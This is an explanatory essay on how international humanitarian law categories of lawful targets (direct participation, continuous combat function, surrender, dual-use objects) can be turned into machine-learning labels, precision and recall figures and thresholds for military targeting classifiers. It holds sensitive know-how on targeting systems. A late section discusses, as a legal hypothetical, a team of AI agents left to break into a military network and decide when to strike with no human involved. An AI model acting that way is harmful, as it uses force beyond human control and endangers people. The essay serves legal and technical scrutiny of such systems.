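# Turning Legal Categories of Who May Be Attacked into Machine Learning Labels

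## Who may be attacked, and how a classifier learns a category

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how parties fight once a war has begun. It permits attacks on some people and objects and forbids attacks on others. A classifier is a computer program that takes an input, such as a photograph, a report or a file of records, and assigns it to one of a few categories that its makers chose beforehand. Armed forces have begun to use classifiers to help find and rank targets. To build one, developers must turn a legal category into a label that the program can learn from examples.

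People mostly agree on the labels for some categories, such as whether a clear photograph shows a truck. Whether a party to a conflict may lawfully attack the truck's driver is harder to label, because the answer can depend on which organisation the driver belongs to, what the driver is doing at the time, and how a government's lawyers interpret a phrase that no treaty defines.

### The people and objects a party may attack

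The basic rule is the principle of distinction. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I (AP I), the 1977 treaty that sets out the main rules on attacks, requires parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Some states have never joined AP I, but much of the law on the conduct of hostilities applies as custom, in wars between states and in wars that involve armed groups, according to the online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral humanitarian organisation that promotes and interprets this law.

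In a war between states, a combatant is any member of the armed forces other than medical personnel and chaplains. This status depends on membership rather than conduct, so a soldier asleep in barracks is as lawful a target as one who is firing. The treaty defines civilians by exclusion, as anyone who belongs neither to the armed forces nor to a *levée en masse*, the inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an invader. This is awkward for anyone writing labels, because the category "civilian" has no distinguishing features of its own.

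Article 51(3) protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Lawyers call this conduct direct participation in hostilities (DPH). The loss of protection is temporary, so a civilian who loses it on Monday night may have it back on Tuesday. The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) notes that neither the Geneva Conventions nor their protocols define DPH, and proposes a test with three elements. The experts the ICRC consulted remained divided on parts of that test. The foreword says that the guidance expresses only the ICRC's views and is not binding.

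Armed groups fit this scheme badly. In a war between a government and rebels, the rebels have no formal combatant status, yet it would be odd to treat a full-time fighter as a civilian who takes part in hostilities every day. Under the ICRC's concept of continuous combat function, people whose lasting role is to take a direct part in hostilities are members of the group's armed forces, and they stop being civilians for as long as they hold that role. This function resembles status because it persists between fights, but the evidence for it is mostly conduct, since fighters often wear no uniform and mix with everyone else. If a farmer who fights at night has a continuous combat function, the ICRC's reading allows an enemy to attack in the daytime too, but if the farmer joins in only now and then, the daytime attack is unlawful. An observer watching the farmer work in the field at noon could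 not tell the two cases apart.

Capture, surrender and incapacity protect people who could otherwise be lawfully attacked. Article 41 forbids attack on a person who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because they are in the enemy's power, have clearly expressed an intention to surrender, or are unable to resist because of wounds or sickness. The protection lasts as long as the person abstains from any hostile act and does not try to escape. A uniformed soldier who is a lawful target can therefore become protected within seconds by raising both hands. The rule also covers people whom the attacker should have recognised as *hors de combat*, even if the attacker did not.

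Article 52(2) sets a two-part test for objects. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets the first part by its nature. A school can meet it only through another criterion, such as its use when fighters store weapons there, and it can become a civilian object again once they leave.

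| Category | What decides who or what belongs | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Combatant in state armed forces | Status | Leaving the forces; falling *hors de combat* |
| Member of an organised armed group | A lasting function, on the ICRC's reading | Giving up the function; falling *hors de combat* |
| Civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities | Conduct | The end of the act |
| Person *hors de combat* | Capture, surrender or incapacity | A hostile act or an attempt to escape |
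| Military objective (object) | Nature, location, purpose or use | A new use, or a new military situation |

An attack on a correctly categorized target can still be unlawful. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack on a military objective if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Whether the harm is excessive depends on who is nearby and what the attack is meant to achieve, so a label attached to one person cannot show whether an attack is proportionate.

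Under Article 57, those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the objectives are neither civilians nor civilian objects. They must also call off an attack, or put it on hold, once it is clear that the target is not military. If doubt remains about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 presumes that the person is. The word "feasible" is open to interpretation. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, reports that it is usually defined as "practicable or practically possible", taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf interprets this to mean that a precaution is feasible when the civilian harm it avoids outweighs the military disadvantage it causes. On that reading, what the duty requires of a classifier depends on how often the classifier errs.

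### Examples, labels and thresholds

Developers usually build classifiers with supervised learning. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes this as training a model on data that supply the correct output for each input. For example, a developer might want a program that finds military trucks in aerial photographs.

Each photograph is an *example*. Its *features* are the information the program works from, such as the vehicle's length and outline or the raw pixels. Annotators give every photograph a *label*, "military truck" or "other", following an *annotation guide*, which is a set of written instructions covering questions such as whether a civilian lorry painted green counts as a military truck. If two annotators disagree, somebody picks one answer. The label the developer treats as correct is the *reference label*. The developer then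 splits the photographs at random into a *training set* and a *test set*. The program adjusts its internal numbers on the training set until its outputs come close to the reference labels. The developer holds back the test set until the end, then uses it to measure how the program does on photographs it was not trained on.

The same annotators labelled both the training set and the test set, using the same guide. If the guide wrongly counts green civilian lorries as military, the program learns that mistake in training, and the test then counts it as correct.

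The program's output is usually a score. In a spam filter described in a Saylor Academy course text, the score is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that an email is spam. A *threshold* turns the score into a decision. If the threshold is 0.7, the filter flags every email that scores 0.7 or more. Somebody has to choose the threshold, because the training data doesn't determine it.

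Now suppose the truck program has a test set of 1,000 photographs, of which 100 carry the reference label "military truck". These numbers are invented. A table of this sort is called a confusion matrix:

| | Reference label: military truck | Reference label: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags it | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Program does not flag it | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

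*Precision* is the share of flagged cases that truly belong to the class: 80 of 120, or 67%. *Recall* is the share of the class that the program finds: 80 of 100, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of cases outside the class that the program wrongly flags: 40 of 900, or 4.4%. In symbols, with TP for true positives (80), FP for false positives (40), FN for false negatives (20) and TN for true negatives (860):

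- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

The same forty mistakes are a third of the flags but less than a twentieth of the other vehicles. People easily confuse these two figures. Even Wolf uses "rate of false positives" for both, in one place for the share of non-targets that a method wrongly classifies as targets, and in another for the share of flagged people who turn out not to be targets. A legal adviser who hears that a system has "four per cent false positives" needs to know whether that means four per cent of the non-targets or four per cent of the flags.

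The gap between the two grows when the class is rare. If the photographs contained 9,000 other vehicles instead of 900, with the same 100 military trucks and the same error rates, the false-positive rate would still be 4.4%. But the program would raise 400 false flags alongside its 80 correct ones, and precision would drop to 17%. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the program gets right, does not show this problem. In the original table it is 94%, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 90%. Google, in its machine learning course, advises against using accuracy when one class is much larger than the other.

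Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another. If the developer raises it until the program flags only 60 photographs, 55 of them correctly, precision rises to 92% and recall falls to 55%. The program then flags fewer civilian lorries but misses nearly half the military trucks. Google describes this inverse relationship as common but does not say where to set the threshold. For a spam filter, that choice matters mainly to the owner of the inbox.

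### A thing seen and a legal conclusion

All of these figures measure how well the program reproduces the reference label the annotators wrote down, so interpreting the figures depends on what that label means.

Annotators can label a photograph of a man with a rifle beside a truck "truck" and "person with rifle" by looking, and if they disagree, a sharper picture will probably settle it. A sharper picture won't help them decide whether the man is a "lawful target". He may be an enemy soldier, or a civilian such as a police officer or a herdsman guarding animals. He may also be a fighter who is about to put down the rifle and surrender, in which case the correct label changes seconds after the photograph is taken. The annotator needs facts from outside the frame and a view of the law to apply to them. In its *Frequently asked questions* (2026), the ICRC makes the same point about weapons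 that attack people without further human intervention: the signals that someone is surrendering, injured or directly participating in hostilities depend heavily on context, and the person's status can change quickly.

Unlike the label "truck" on a photograph of a truck, a legal label can become outdated. Colijn and Podar list changed legal definitions, along with new uniforms, among the causes of model drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs when the world changes but the model isn't updated. If a ministry narrows its reading of DPH, some of its old labels immediately become wrong, even though the data hasn't changed.

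Most annotation guides for military targeting are not public, but political scientists have written guides, which they call codebooks, for the related task of sorting reports of violence by who attacked whom. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) includes a codebook with an entry for government attacks on "non-state combatants", defined as violence that state combatants initiate against combatant non-state groups or clandestine agents. The entry covers American and NATO attacks on militants in Pakistan with manned aircraft or artillery, but drone attacks have their own category. In its positive example, the army kills four militants during a crackdown; in its negative example, armed men open fire on police. The instructions are careful, but they define "non-state combatants" using the word "combatant", and an annotator with only a news report has little choice but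 to accept the reporter's word "militants" as a finding of fact.

*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) audits a codebook that has separate labels for attacks on civilians and attacks on non-state combatants. It includes six short reports in which security forces destroy or bombard the hideouts or houses of militants, suspected militants or outlaws. None of the six mentions a casualty or a two-sided fight. Three have the reference label for attacks on civilians, and three have the one for attacks on non-state combatants. The model chose "non-state combatants" for all six, so its precision on them was 50%, but nobody could tell from the reports alone which three it got wrong.

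The three reports with the combatant label all mention helicopter gunships or jets, while the other three describe police or ground forces demolishing buildings. Perhaps the annotators followed an unwritten rule that an air strike means combat. If so, they labeled the victims according to the weapon used. Six sentences are too few to be sure, and these are researchers' labels for news items, so no strike depends on them. But such a rule would have the same effect on the labels in a military data set.

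Wolf's terms help to separate the two kinds of question. *Legal qualification* is the decision that a person or a whole group, such as all active members of armed group X who are not *hors de combat*, is a lawful target. A group that a force has qualified in this way is a *target class*. *Classification* is the decision whether a particular person belongs to that class. Wolf finds few concrete signs that states intend to hand legal qualification to software, so a program will normally only classify. The label "lawful target" combines both decisions, so a reviewer who later finds it wrong cannot tell whether the lawyers misread the treaty or the analysts misjudged the person.

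### Systems that advise and systems that attack

Classifiers are used for targeting in two kinds of system. A *decision-support system* is software that proposes or ranks targets, or supplies other information, to a person who decides whether to attack. An *autonomous weapon*, once somebody has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. It compares what its sensors detect with a target profile, such as the shape, speed or radar signature of a military vehicle. It need not use machine learning. The ICRC gives the example of anti-missile defences on warships, and notes that air-defence systems generally run on simple rules.

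*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes targeting as a cycle of four phases: setting goals, identifying and listing targets, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. It places autonomous weapons only in the third phase. Decision-support systems can be used in all four, though their use in setting goals is still mostly aspirational. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it.

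It is unclear how much reassurance that person should provide. Under time pressure, people tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgement (automation bias), and the ICRC warns that operators may end up rubber-stamping what the system proposes. The same equipment can also change category depending on its mode. Blanchard and Bruun point out that the American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself.

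People also make many of the choices when weapons are autonomous, but they make them earlier. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes target selection as a process in which legal, operational and other criteria gradually narrow a pool of candidates. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* lists what people must settle before launch: the criteria that define a category of targets, the profile that the system matches against, and the level of confidence that a match must reach. In machine learning terms, these are a label, a set of features and a threshold. Whoever sets them has taken part in the targeting decision, perhaps years ahead and far from the war.

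The legal duties stay with people in either case. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC said that the humans who use a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law. A dedicated treaty is unlikely to change the law soon. In November, the ICRC (2026) regretted that the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons, had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. For now, anyone judging a targeting classifier must use the general law.

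### From the treaty text to the strike

Wolf argues that the duty to verify under Article 57 covers every stage at which a precaution could keep a civilian from becoming a target by mistake. On that reading, it would reach the people who write labels as well as the operator who looks at a flagged name. In one of Wolf's examples, a force has carefully and correctly identified a factory as a military objective. To protect the pilots, the commander orders the attack from so high that they cannot tell the factory from similar civilian ones, and they bomb the wrong one. The example shows how a decision at one stage can undo the care taken at another. The argument rests more on the rule's purpose than on its wording, which names only "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but it is hard to see how the rule could protect anyone on a narrower reading.

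A legal category passes through five stages on its way to a strike and can go astray at each of them. The list ends with two checks that might catch the error: a legal review, which is due before the system enters use, and an audit, which looks back:

1. *Legal reading.* Lawyers decide what the category means, and with it what the label is to stand for.
2. *Observable signs.* Developers look for things that sensors and records can capture and that tend to go with the legal facts, as a uniform goes with membership of an army.
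3. *Annotation guide.* Somebody writes the instructions that turn those signs into labels, and annotators apply them to thousands of cases, including the ones the instructions did not foresee.
4. *Threshold.* Somebody chooses the score at which a case becomes a flag.
5. *Use.* An operator accepts or rejects the flag, or a weapon acts on it.
6. *Review.* Before a force adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 of AP I obliges the state to determine whether its use would break the law.
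7. *Audit.* Investigators go back over the data, the model and the strikes, and try to find out which people the label really picked out.

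## Deciding which reading of the law the label stands for

Suppose a man assembles roadside bombs in a workshop for an armed group and never goes near the fighting. Legal experts who met repeatedly to discuss such cases could not agree whether building bombs can by itself make a civilian lose protection from attack. An annotator reviewing the man's file can only choose a label, so somebody has to settle the question before labelling begins. Otherwise, each annotator will decide it alone, and the same label will stand for different readings of the law.

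The ICRC's 2009 guidance, the US Department of Defense's manual, and a 2006 judgment of the Israeli Supreme Court differ on who may be attacked. All three include a gunman in the middle of a firefight, but they disagree about many of the people who make the fighting possible.

### The ICRC's reading

The ICRC developed its reading after five meetings between 2003 and 2008, each with 40 to 50 experts, and its legal adviser Nils Melzer wrote the text. On this reading, direct participation in hostilities (DPH) is always a specific act, which must meet three conditions at once.

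To meet the *threshold of harm*, an act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack. The harm need not actually occur, and military harm need not be violent. Tapping the enemy high command's telephones or clearing the enemy's mines meets the threshold, but refusing to act as an informer does not.

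*Direct causation* requires that the act bring about the harm in one causal step. Paying for weapons, making them and training recruits all build up a party's capacity to do harm later, so they normally count as indirect participation. Because modern operations divide the work among many people, the ICRC also counts an act that does not itself cause the harm if it is an integral part of a concrete and coordinated tactical operation that does. In a drone strike, this covers the person who marks the target and the radio operator who passes on the order, as well as whoever fires the missile. Whether an act qualifies does not depend on whether it is indispensable. An army cannot fight without food, but supplying food is indirect participation, even right beside a firing position. A lookout at an ambush takes a direct part even if the ambush would have succeeded without one.

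*Belligerent nexus* requires that the act be designed to support one party to the conflict by harming another. Civilians who block a road so that insurgents can escape meet this requirement, while refugees who hold up an army by crowding the same road do not, though the two scenes might look identical in an aerial photograph. The ICRC looks at the objective purpose of the act and generally ignores private motives, so even a person forced by fighters to take part can lose protection, but a driver who doesn't know there is a bomb in the vehicle keeps that protection.

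Participation includes preparing for a specific act, travelling to it and returning. It ends once the person has physically separated from the operation, for example by hiding the weapon and going back to other activities. Loading bombs onto an aircraft for tomorrow's attack counts as participation, even if the crew will choose the target in flight, but moving bombs to a storehouse for unspecified later use does not.

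Continuous combat function applies these conditions to a person's role instead of a single act. A recruit whom a group has trained and equipped to fight can hold the function before taking part in any fighting. Recruiters, trainers, financiers and propagandists do not hold it, however long they serve, unless their work also includes direct participation in hostilities. Nor do people who only buy, smuggle or make weapons outside specific operations. A member can leave without announcing it, by staying away from the group permanently and returning to civilian life.

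### The American and Israeli readings

The United States has not ratified AP I. The December 2016 text of the *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) supports the principle behind the treaty's rule on direct participation in hostilities (DPH) but rejects significant parts of the ICRC's guidance. The manual recognises two separate grounds for attacking someone who is not in a state's armed forces: belonging to a hostile armed group, and taking a direct part in hostilities.

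Membership can be formal or functional. An oath or a membership list may show formal membership. Functional membership may follow from obeying the group's directions, from fighting for it often or intensively enough, or from doing work like that of an army's combat, combat support or combat service support troops, the last of whom handle supply and similar work behind the fighting. The department justifies treating all members alike on the grounds that one can attribute the group's hostile intent to each of them and that the group can assign any of them to combat at any time. A member who leaves must make this clear to the opposing forces.

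For civilians outside such groups, the department uses a list of considerations, including how much harm the act does, how closely it is connected to the fighting, its purpose, its military significance, and whether armed forces traditionally do it. The department does not assign weights or specify how many considerations must be present. It counts planning an attack and acting as a bodyguard for an enemy combatant as direct participation, but not buying war bonds or working in a munitions factory far from military operations. However, the general standard covers acts that effectively and substantially help an enemy to "conduct or sustain combat operations", and it doesn't clearly limit what counts as helping to "sustain" them.

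The department revised the manual in July 2023 and reversed its earlier position that customary law does not presume civilian status, as the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) explains. Anyone who bases a label on the manual should therefore record the edition and check for a later one.

The Israeli case, *Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel*, concerned the state's policy of killing selected members of Palestinian armed groups. The court treated the conflict as international and held that independent groups of this kind consist of civilians, so the state had to show direct participation and not just membership. The court interpreted "direct" broadly to include planning an attack, deciding on it, sending others to carry it out, collecting intelligence on the army, and driving ammunition to the place where fighters will use it. It classed selling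 food or medicine to fighters, giving them money and providing general logistical support as indirect.

The judges were equally concerned with how long the loss of protection lasts. A civilian who has joined such an organisation and commits a chain of hostile acts with short rests between them loses protection for the whole chain, because the court regarded each rest as preparation for the next act. Someone who took part once or sporadically and then broke away keeps protection. The judges found that customary law had not settled the "gray" cases between these two, and they required each one to be examined individually.

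### How close an act must be to the harm

The ICRC argues for a strict causal test because a looser one would deprive much of the population of protection. In a modern war, farmers feed the army and taxpayers pay for it, so a test that required only material facilitation of harm would cover the whole war effort. An attacker who struck something nearby would also not have to count harm to these people, because the proportionality rule excludes civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities.

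Kenneth Watkin, a former head of the Canadian military's legal service, replied that a strict test divides up a group activity. In a 2010 article that the Department of Defense quotes, he described bomb cells in Iraq whose most skilled builder also taught, while others supplied reconnaissance, a safe house, food and the vehicle. Watkin thought it artificial to limit participation to those who place or detonate the explosives. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, found the "one causal step" formula underspecified even for traditional cases. He would include acts that are operationally essential to other people's attacks.

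Melzer's text is less narrow than this criticism suggests. Someone who prepares a weapon or gathers intelligence for a particular attack almost certainly takes a direct part in hostilities on the ICRC's reading too. The dispute is about someone who makes bombs to stockpile rather than for a particular attack. A workshop that makes a few bombs a month for one cell looks closer to the attack than a state munitions factory, and this comparison divided the ICRC's experts. But Watkin's list also includes whoever supplies the food, and it is hard to limit a test that reaches that far.

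The ICRC's test depends on whether the builder had a particular attack in mind. An annotator can seldom tell this from a photograph of the workshop or a record of chemicals bought.

### The fighter who goes home

On the ICRC's reading, a civilian who fights, goes home and fights again repeatedly loses and regains protection, which lawyers call the revolving door. The ICRC describes this as "an integral part, not a malfunction" of IHL. It argues mainly that soldiers who find a man at home cannot reliably establish that he has fought persistently and means to do so again, and that if they attack on such guesses they will also kill people who have never fought.

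Critics find the result hard to defend. Watkin compared it to a carnival shooting gallery, in which soldiers must wait for an opponent to pop out from behind a door. Bill Boothby, a former legal officer in the Royal Air Force, argued that a persistent fighter probably checks equipment and refines plans between acts, so it is artificial to treat that person like an uninvolved civilian. The Department of Defense argues that the revolving door would unfairly give the "farmer by day" better protection than a lawful combatant, who may be attacked even while asleep. Under the Department's reading, a person with a pattern of participation stays open to attack between acts and regains protection only by stopping permanently.

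The ICRC partly accepts the point about fairness. It agrees that members of organised groups should not regain protection each time they stop fighting, and it allows an attacker to infer a continuous combat function from repeated fighting if the circumstances suggest a lasting role. The ICRC therefore accepts repetition as possible evidence of membership, while the Department of Defense treats a pattern of fighting as enough without membership. They disagree mostly about people who fight repeatedly but either belong to no group or cannot be shown to belong to one.

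Neither side gives a number of attacks or a length of time. Watkin thought that any act after the first would start to show a pattern, but "starting to show" is not a usable label for annotators. A threshold such as "three attacks in six months" would be the guide writer's own, with no basis in either reading.

The ICRC doubts that anyone can reliably predict whether a civilian will fight again, even one who has fought repeatedly, so training a program to make that prediction may not avoid the problem. The training data would also have gaps. If an attack kills a person between acts of fighting, nobody can observe whether that person would have fought again, so the reference label would be missing in exactly the cases that the force considered strong enough to act on.

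### Groups with cooks, clerks and schools

Some armed movements also run schools, clinics and political offices. A label such as "Hamas operative" could cover only fighters, or it could also cover a payroll clerk in one of those offices.

The ICRC distinguishes a non-state party from its armed forces and counts only those forces as an organised armed group. It does not base membership on abstract affiliation or family ties, since people may be affiliated with a movement through clan or forced recruitment. That is a strong reason to be cautious about any label built from contacts or lists of names.

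Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, objects that the ICRC lets people support an armed group as soldiers support an army without facing the same risk of attack. Krebsbach, a US Marine Corps lawyer writing in a personal capacity, would ask whether someone formally or continuously performs functions that ordinarily belong to a member of a state's armed forces. By this reasoning, a rebel cook should be a lawful target because a uniformed army cook is one.

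Krebsbach cites the case of Al-Bihani, who cooked for an armed group in Afghanistan and carried a weapon the group had issued. In 2010 an American appeals judge called it "senseless" to permit force against the fighters at the front but not against the armed people who enabled them to fight. But the case was about detention, and the Department of Defense notes that the power to detain extends beyond direct participation in hostilities. Several signs of membership in its manual, such as access to a group's safehouses or travel on its clandestine routes, also rest on detention cases. These cases are weak support for a label that may lead to a strike, because a court that finds a mistake can release a detainee.

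The ICRC compares the rebel cook to a civilian contractor who accompanies a state's army and keeps civilian protection. The imbalance remains, because states also have cooks in uniform. But states formally enlist their soldiers, and most armed groups have no equivalent act that would distinguish a cook who has joined from a villager who sells them bread.

The American reading attaches membership to an "armed group", so whoever defines the label must also decide where that group ends and the wider movement begins. A teacher in the movement's school does nothing that soldiers normally do, but a payroll clerk might.

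### Six people under three readings

The people in the table are invented. "Lawful target" means only that the reading permits an attack directed at the person at that moment. The entries for the driver and the lookout stop applying when their participation ends.

| Person | ICRC | US Department of Defense | Israeli Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb assembler: makes bombs for stock in a distant workshop as a regular job for the group | Protected, though the ICRC's experts disagreed about bomb-making | Probably a lawful target, as a functional member | No clear answer: planners are direct participants, general logistical support is indirect |
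| Ammunition driver: a villager paid for one trip, now on the way to a firing position | Lawful target | Lawful target | Lawful target |
| Lookout: a villager watching the road during an ambush | Lawful target | Lawful target | Lawful target |
| Cook: unarmed, works full time in the group's camp | Protected | Probably a lawful target, as a functional member | Probably protected |
| Financier: manages the group's money full time | Protected | No clear answer: depends on whether the work resembles a support role in an army | Protected |
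| Part-time fighter: took part in four ambushes in three months, now at home on the farm | Protected if the fighting was sporadic; lawful target if it shows a continuous combat function | Lawful target, because of the pattern | Lawful target if the person has joined the group and is resting between attacks; otherwise a case-by-case question |

All three readings classify the driver and the lookout the same way, because their acts belong to one identifiable attack. The readings differ when the evidence concerns a person's job or history. This is a problem for machine learning because records collected over months show jobs and histories better than they show what a person is doing now.

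The choice of reading also changes how good a classifier appears to be. In a hypothetical movement of 1,000 people, 400 are fighters, 400 make weapons or do support work for the fighting wing, and 200 staff the movement's schools and offices. A program flags 500 of them: 380 fighters, 110 weapon-makers and support workers, and 10 school and office staff. If the ICRC's reading makes only the fighters lawful targets, then 76% of the people flagged are lawful targets, and the program has found 95% of all lawful targets. If the American reading also covers the weapon-makers and support workers, those figures become 98% and 61%.

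| Measure | Label follows the ICRC | Label follows the US reading |
|---|---|---|
| People who belong to the class | 400 | 800 |
| Correct flags out of 500 | 380 | 490 |
| Precision | 76% | 98% |
| Recall | 95% | 61% |
| False-positive rate | 120 of 600 (20%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |

The same program flags the same people in both columns. A developer who reports 98% precision without saying which reading of the law the label uses fails to disclose that the ICRC would consider 110 of the flagged people protected civilians.

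A "lawful target" label should not be treated as an instruction to kill, because even a correct label does not determine how much force an attacker may use. The ICRC argues that force must not exceed what is actually necessary to achieve a legitimate military purpose. Its experts disagreed sharply over whether this could require soldiers to capture someone when they can do so safely. Krebsbach reports criticism that the proposed limit lacks an adequate basis in existing law.

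### Surrender, and objects with two uses

The readings agree that nobody may attack a person who is *hors de combat*, whatever that person did before. The American list also includes people who parachute from an aircraft in distress and those incapacitated by shipwreck. But doing nothing is not surrender. Under an American rules-of-engagement card from Iraq in 2003, an unarmed enemy soldier who sees a US soldier and only stares is a lawful target. The ICRC likewise warns against confusing a fighter's withdrawal from an attack with surrender. A person can become *hors de combat* after a list of names is drawn up, so the label needs a separate field for this status. That field must override every other one, and somebody must check it at the moment of attack.

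People use "dual-use" to describe objects that serve both civilians and armed forces, such as a power station or a bridge, but the legal answer still depends on the two-part test for military objectives. In 1972 American aircraft bombed the Lang Chi hydroelectric plant in North Vietnam, which could supply three quarters of the electricity for Hanoi's industrial and defence needs. According to an account that the Department of Defense quotes, they put twelve bombs through the roof of the generating building without breaching the dam. A single label for the whole site would not have distinguished the building from the dam. An object's label should also be separate from the labels of the people in it. On the ICRC's reading, a truck carrying ammunition from a factory to a port is a military objective, but its civilian driver remains protected, so an attacker must count the driver's probable death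 as civilian harm.

### New kinds of participation

The ICRC's experts considered mines, drones and attacks on computer networks, all of which carry out decisions that people have made. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, ask what happens when a civilian uses software that plans an attack on its own. They imagine three volunteers in a cyber campaign against Russian military targets. The first drafts an attack script with a language model, chooses the target and runs the script. The second uses an AI agent that proposes each step and waits for approval. In both cases a person makes the operative decisions, so the causal test works as before. The third gives a team of agents the goal of breaking into a military logistics provider's network, starts them and walks away. Over hours or days, the agents find weaknesses, write code to exploit them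 and decide when to strike.

Saito and colleagues conclude that this last volunteer does not take a direct part as the ICRC defines it. Many steps separate the launch from the harm, so the launch fails the one-step test. The extension for joint operations does not apply either, because it assumes that other people carry out the remaining steps. This puts the launch in the same category as weapons research, even though the volunteer deliberately started an attack on a military target. They reject the comparison with a mine because whoever lays a mine has already settled how it will select a victim, whereas the agents make choices that nobody settled beforehand.

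The argument has a weakness, because the ICRC counts loading bombs onto an aircraft as direct participation even when the crew will choose the target later. An operation can therefore be concrete before anyone has fixed its details. But that example still involves a human crew, so it does not answer the point about missing people. The American reading has less trouble, since it covers anyone who plans, authorises or implements a combat operation. The experts behind the *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, had already disagreed about an easier case, which was whether supplying malware while knowing of its hostile use is direct participation.

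To make such cases easier to classify, Saito and colleagues propose a five-level scale of how much the person decided before launch. At level 1 the person specifies every step, and at level 5 only an objective. Saito and colleagues put the unattended attack at level 5. Another annotator could reasonably choose level 4, where the person sets the scope and the system chooses targets within it, because the volunteer named the organisation to attack.

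A similar question arises for employees of AI companies. An engineer who trains a general-purpose model that an army later buys does the kind of research and design that the ICRC treats as indirect participation. An engineer who sits with a targeting team and runs the model on current surveillance data resembles the intelligence analyst whom the ICRC counts as a direct participant. An engineer who improves a targeting model every week, but never for a particular strike, is harder to classify.

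On the ICRC's reading, this engineer is probably building capacity and keeps protection. Protection is less certain under the American considerations, which include whether an act is as valuable to the war effort as acts commonly regarded as direct participation. The department's manual quotes a 1989 memorandum by the army lawyer W. Hays Parks, who thought the importance of the American atomic bomb project had made its more than 900 civilian staff liable to attack. Some of the ICRC's experts also doubted whether nuclear weapons scientists should be protected in such an extreme situation. If value to the war effort decides the matter, an engineer could lose protection by improving the model.

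### The choices open to a label's author

One option is to use the narrowest reading and label people as lawful targets only if all the competing readings agree that they are. This gives the best protection against an attack that another state or a later court would consider unlawful, and it suits a coalition whose members read the law differently. The author has to compare the readings category by category, because the ICRC's guidance is not always the narrowest. A trained recruit who has not yet fought can be a lawful target under that guidance, but the Israeli court's reasoning about chains of hostile acts does not clearly reach that person. The military disadvantage of this option is that the program will leave out people whom the force's own lawyers would allow it to attack.

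A state may prefer its national reading because commanders already have to follow it and a reviewer can compare the label with a single official text. That text helps less when it lists considerations without weighting them, since somebody must still turn them into a rule and take responsibility for it. A label based on one state's reading is also harder to use in a coalition. The Department of Defense warns practitioners that coalition partners may use different legal reasoning even when they reach the same result, and in the cases of the cook and the bomb assembler, the results may differ too.

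The author can also record the elements separately: what the person did, for which operation if any, when it began and ended, how often it has happened, and what role the person holds. Lawyers then write a rule that applies a chosen reading to these facts. If a ministry changes its view of bomb-makers, it can change the rule without having annotators review every file again. A reviewer can also run the rules for two readings on the same data and list the people whose labels differ. For most systems this looks like the best choice, provided that the fields contain facts. A field called "direct causation: yes/no" would not meet that condition, because annotators would have to settle the legal dispute themselves to fill it in.

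Separate labels take more work to annotate, and their errors add up. If annotators fill in each of four fields correctly 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will get all four right in only about 66% of cases. Many fields will also have to be marked "unknown", so the rule must specify how to handle those values. Separate fields add very little if an undocumented default treats "unknown" as "no particular operation" for one person and "member of the group" for another.

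The remaining option is to create no legal label. The program might report that a vehicle is carrying crates towards a firing position, and a person with legal advice would decide what that means. This fits the Israeli court's insistence on examining the "gray" cases individually, and it is the safest option where a reading gives no clear answer, as with the American reading of the financier. It works only if that person has the time and information to decide. An operator who sees hundreds of reports a day may come to treat "vehicle carrying crates" as "lawful target", which would turn it into a legal label that nobody had defined.

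## Choosing observable signs to stand in for the legal test

Once lawyers have settled what a label means, developers have to connect it to data. Suppose a drone's camera films a man at night who digs at the edge of a road, puts something into the hole, fills it in and leaves. If he has laid a mine for an army patrol, he has taken a direct part in hostilities. If he has mended a water pipe, he hasn't. The camera records shapes, heat and movement, and none of these is a legal fact. A classifier can only work from signs that a sensor or a database captures and that tend to accompany the legal facts, so somebody has to pick those signs and judge how far to trust them. (This case is fictional, as is every case below without a named source.)

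### The stages between a target class and a located person

Wolf divides targeting with a decision-support system into stages. After legal qualification has defined the target class, the force chooses a method for sorting individuals into members and non-members, such as soldiers who meet people face to face, analysts who read files, or analysts with software. It then chooses the features the method will use to distinguish them. During classification, the software flags a particular person as a member, and an operator confirms or rejects that classification. If nobody knows where the person is, the force must also identify and locate them, which means choosing a method and features again, such as a face or a mobile phone.

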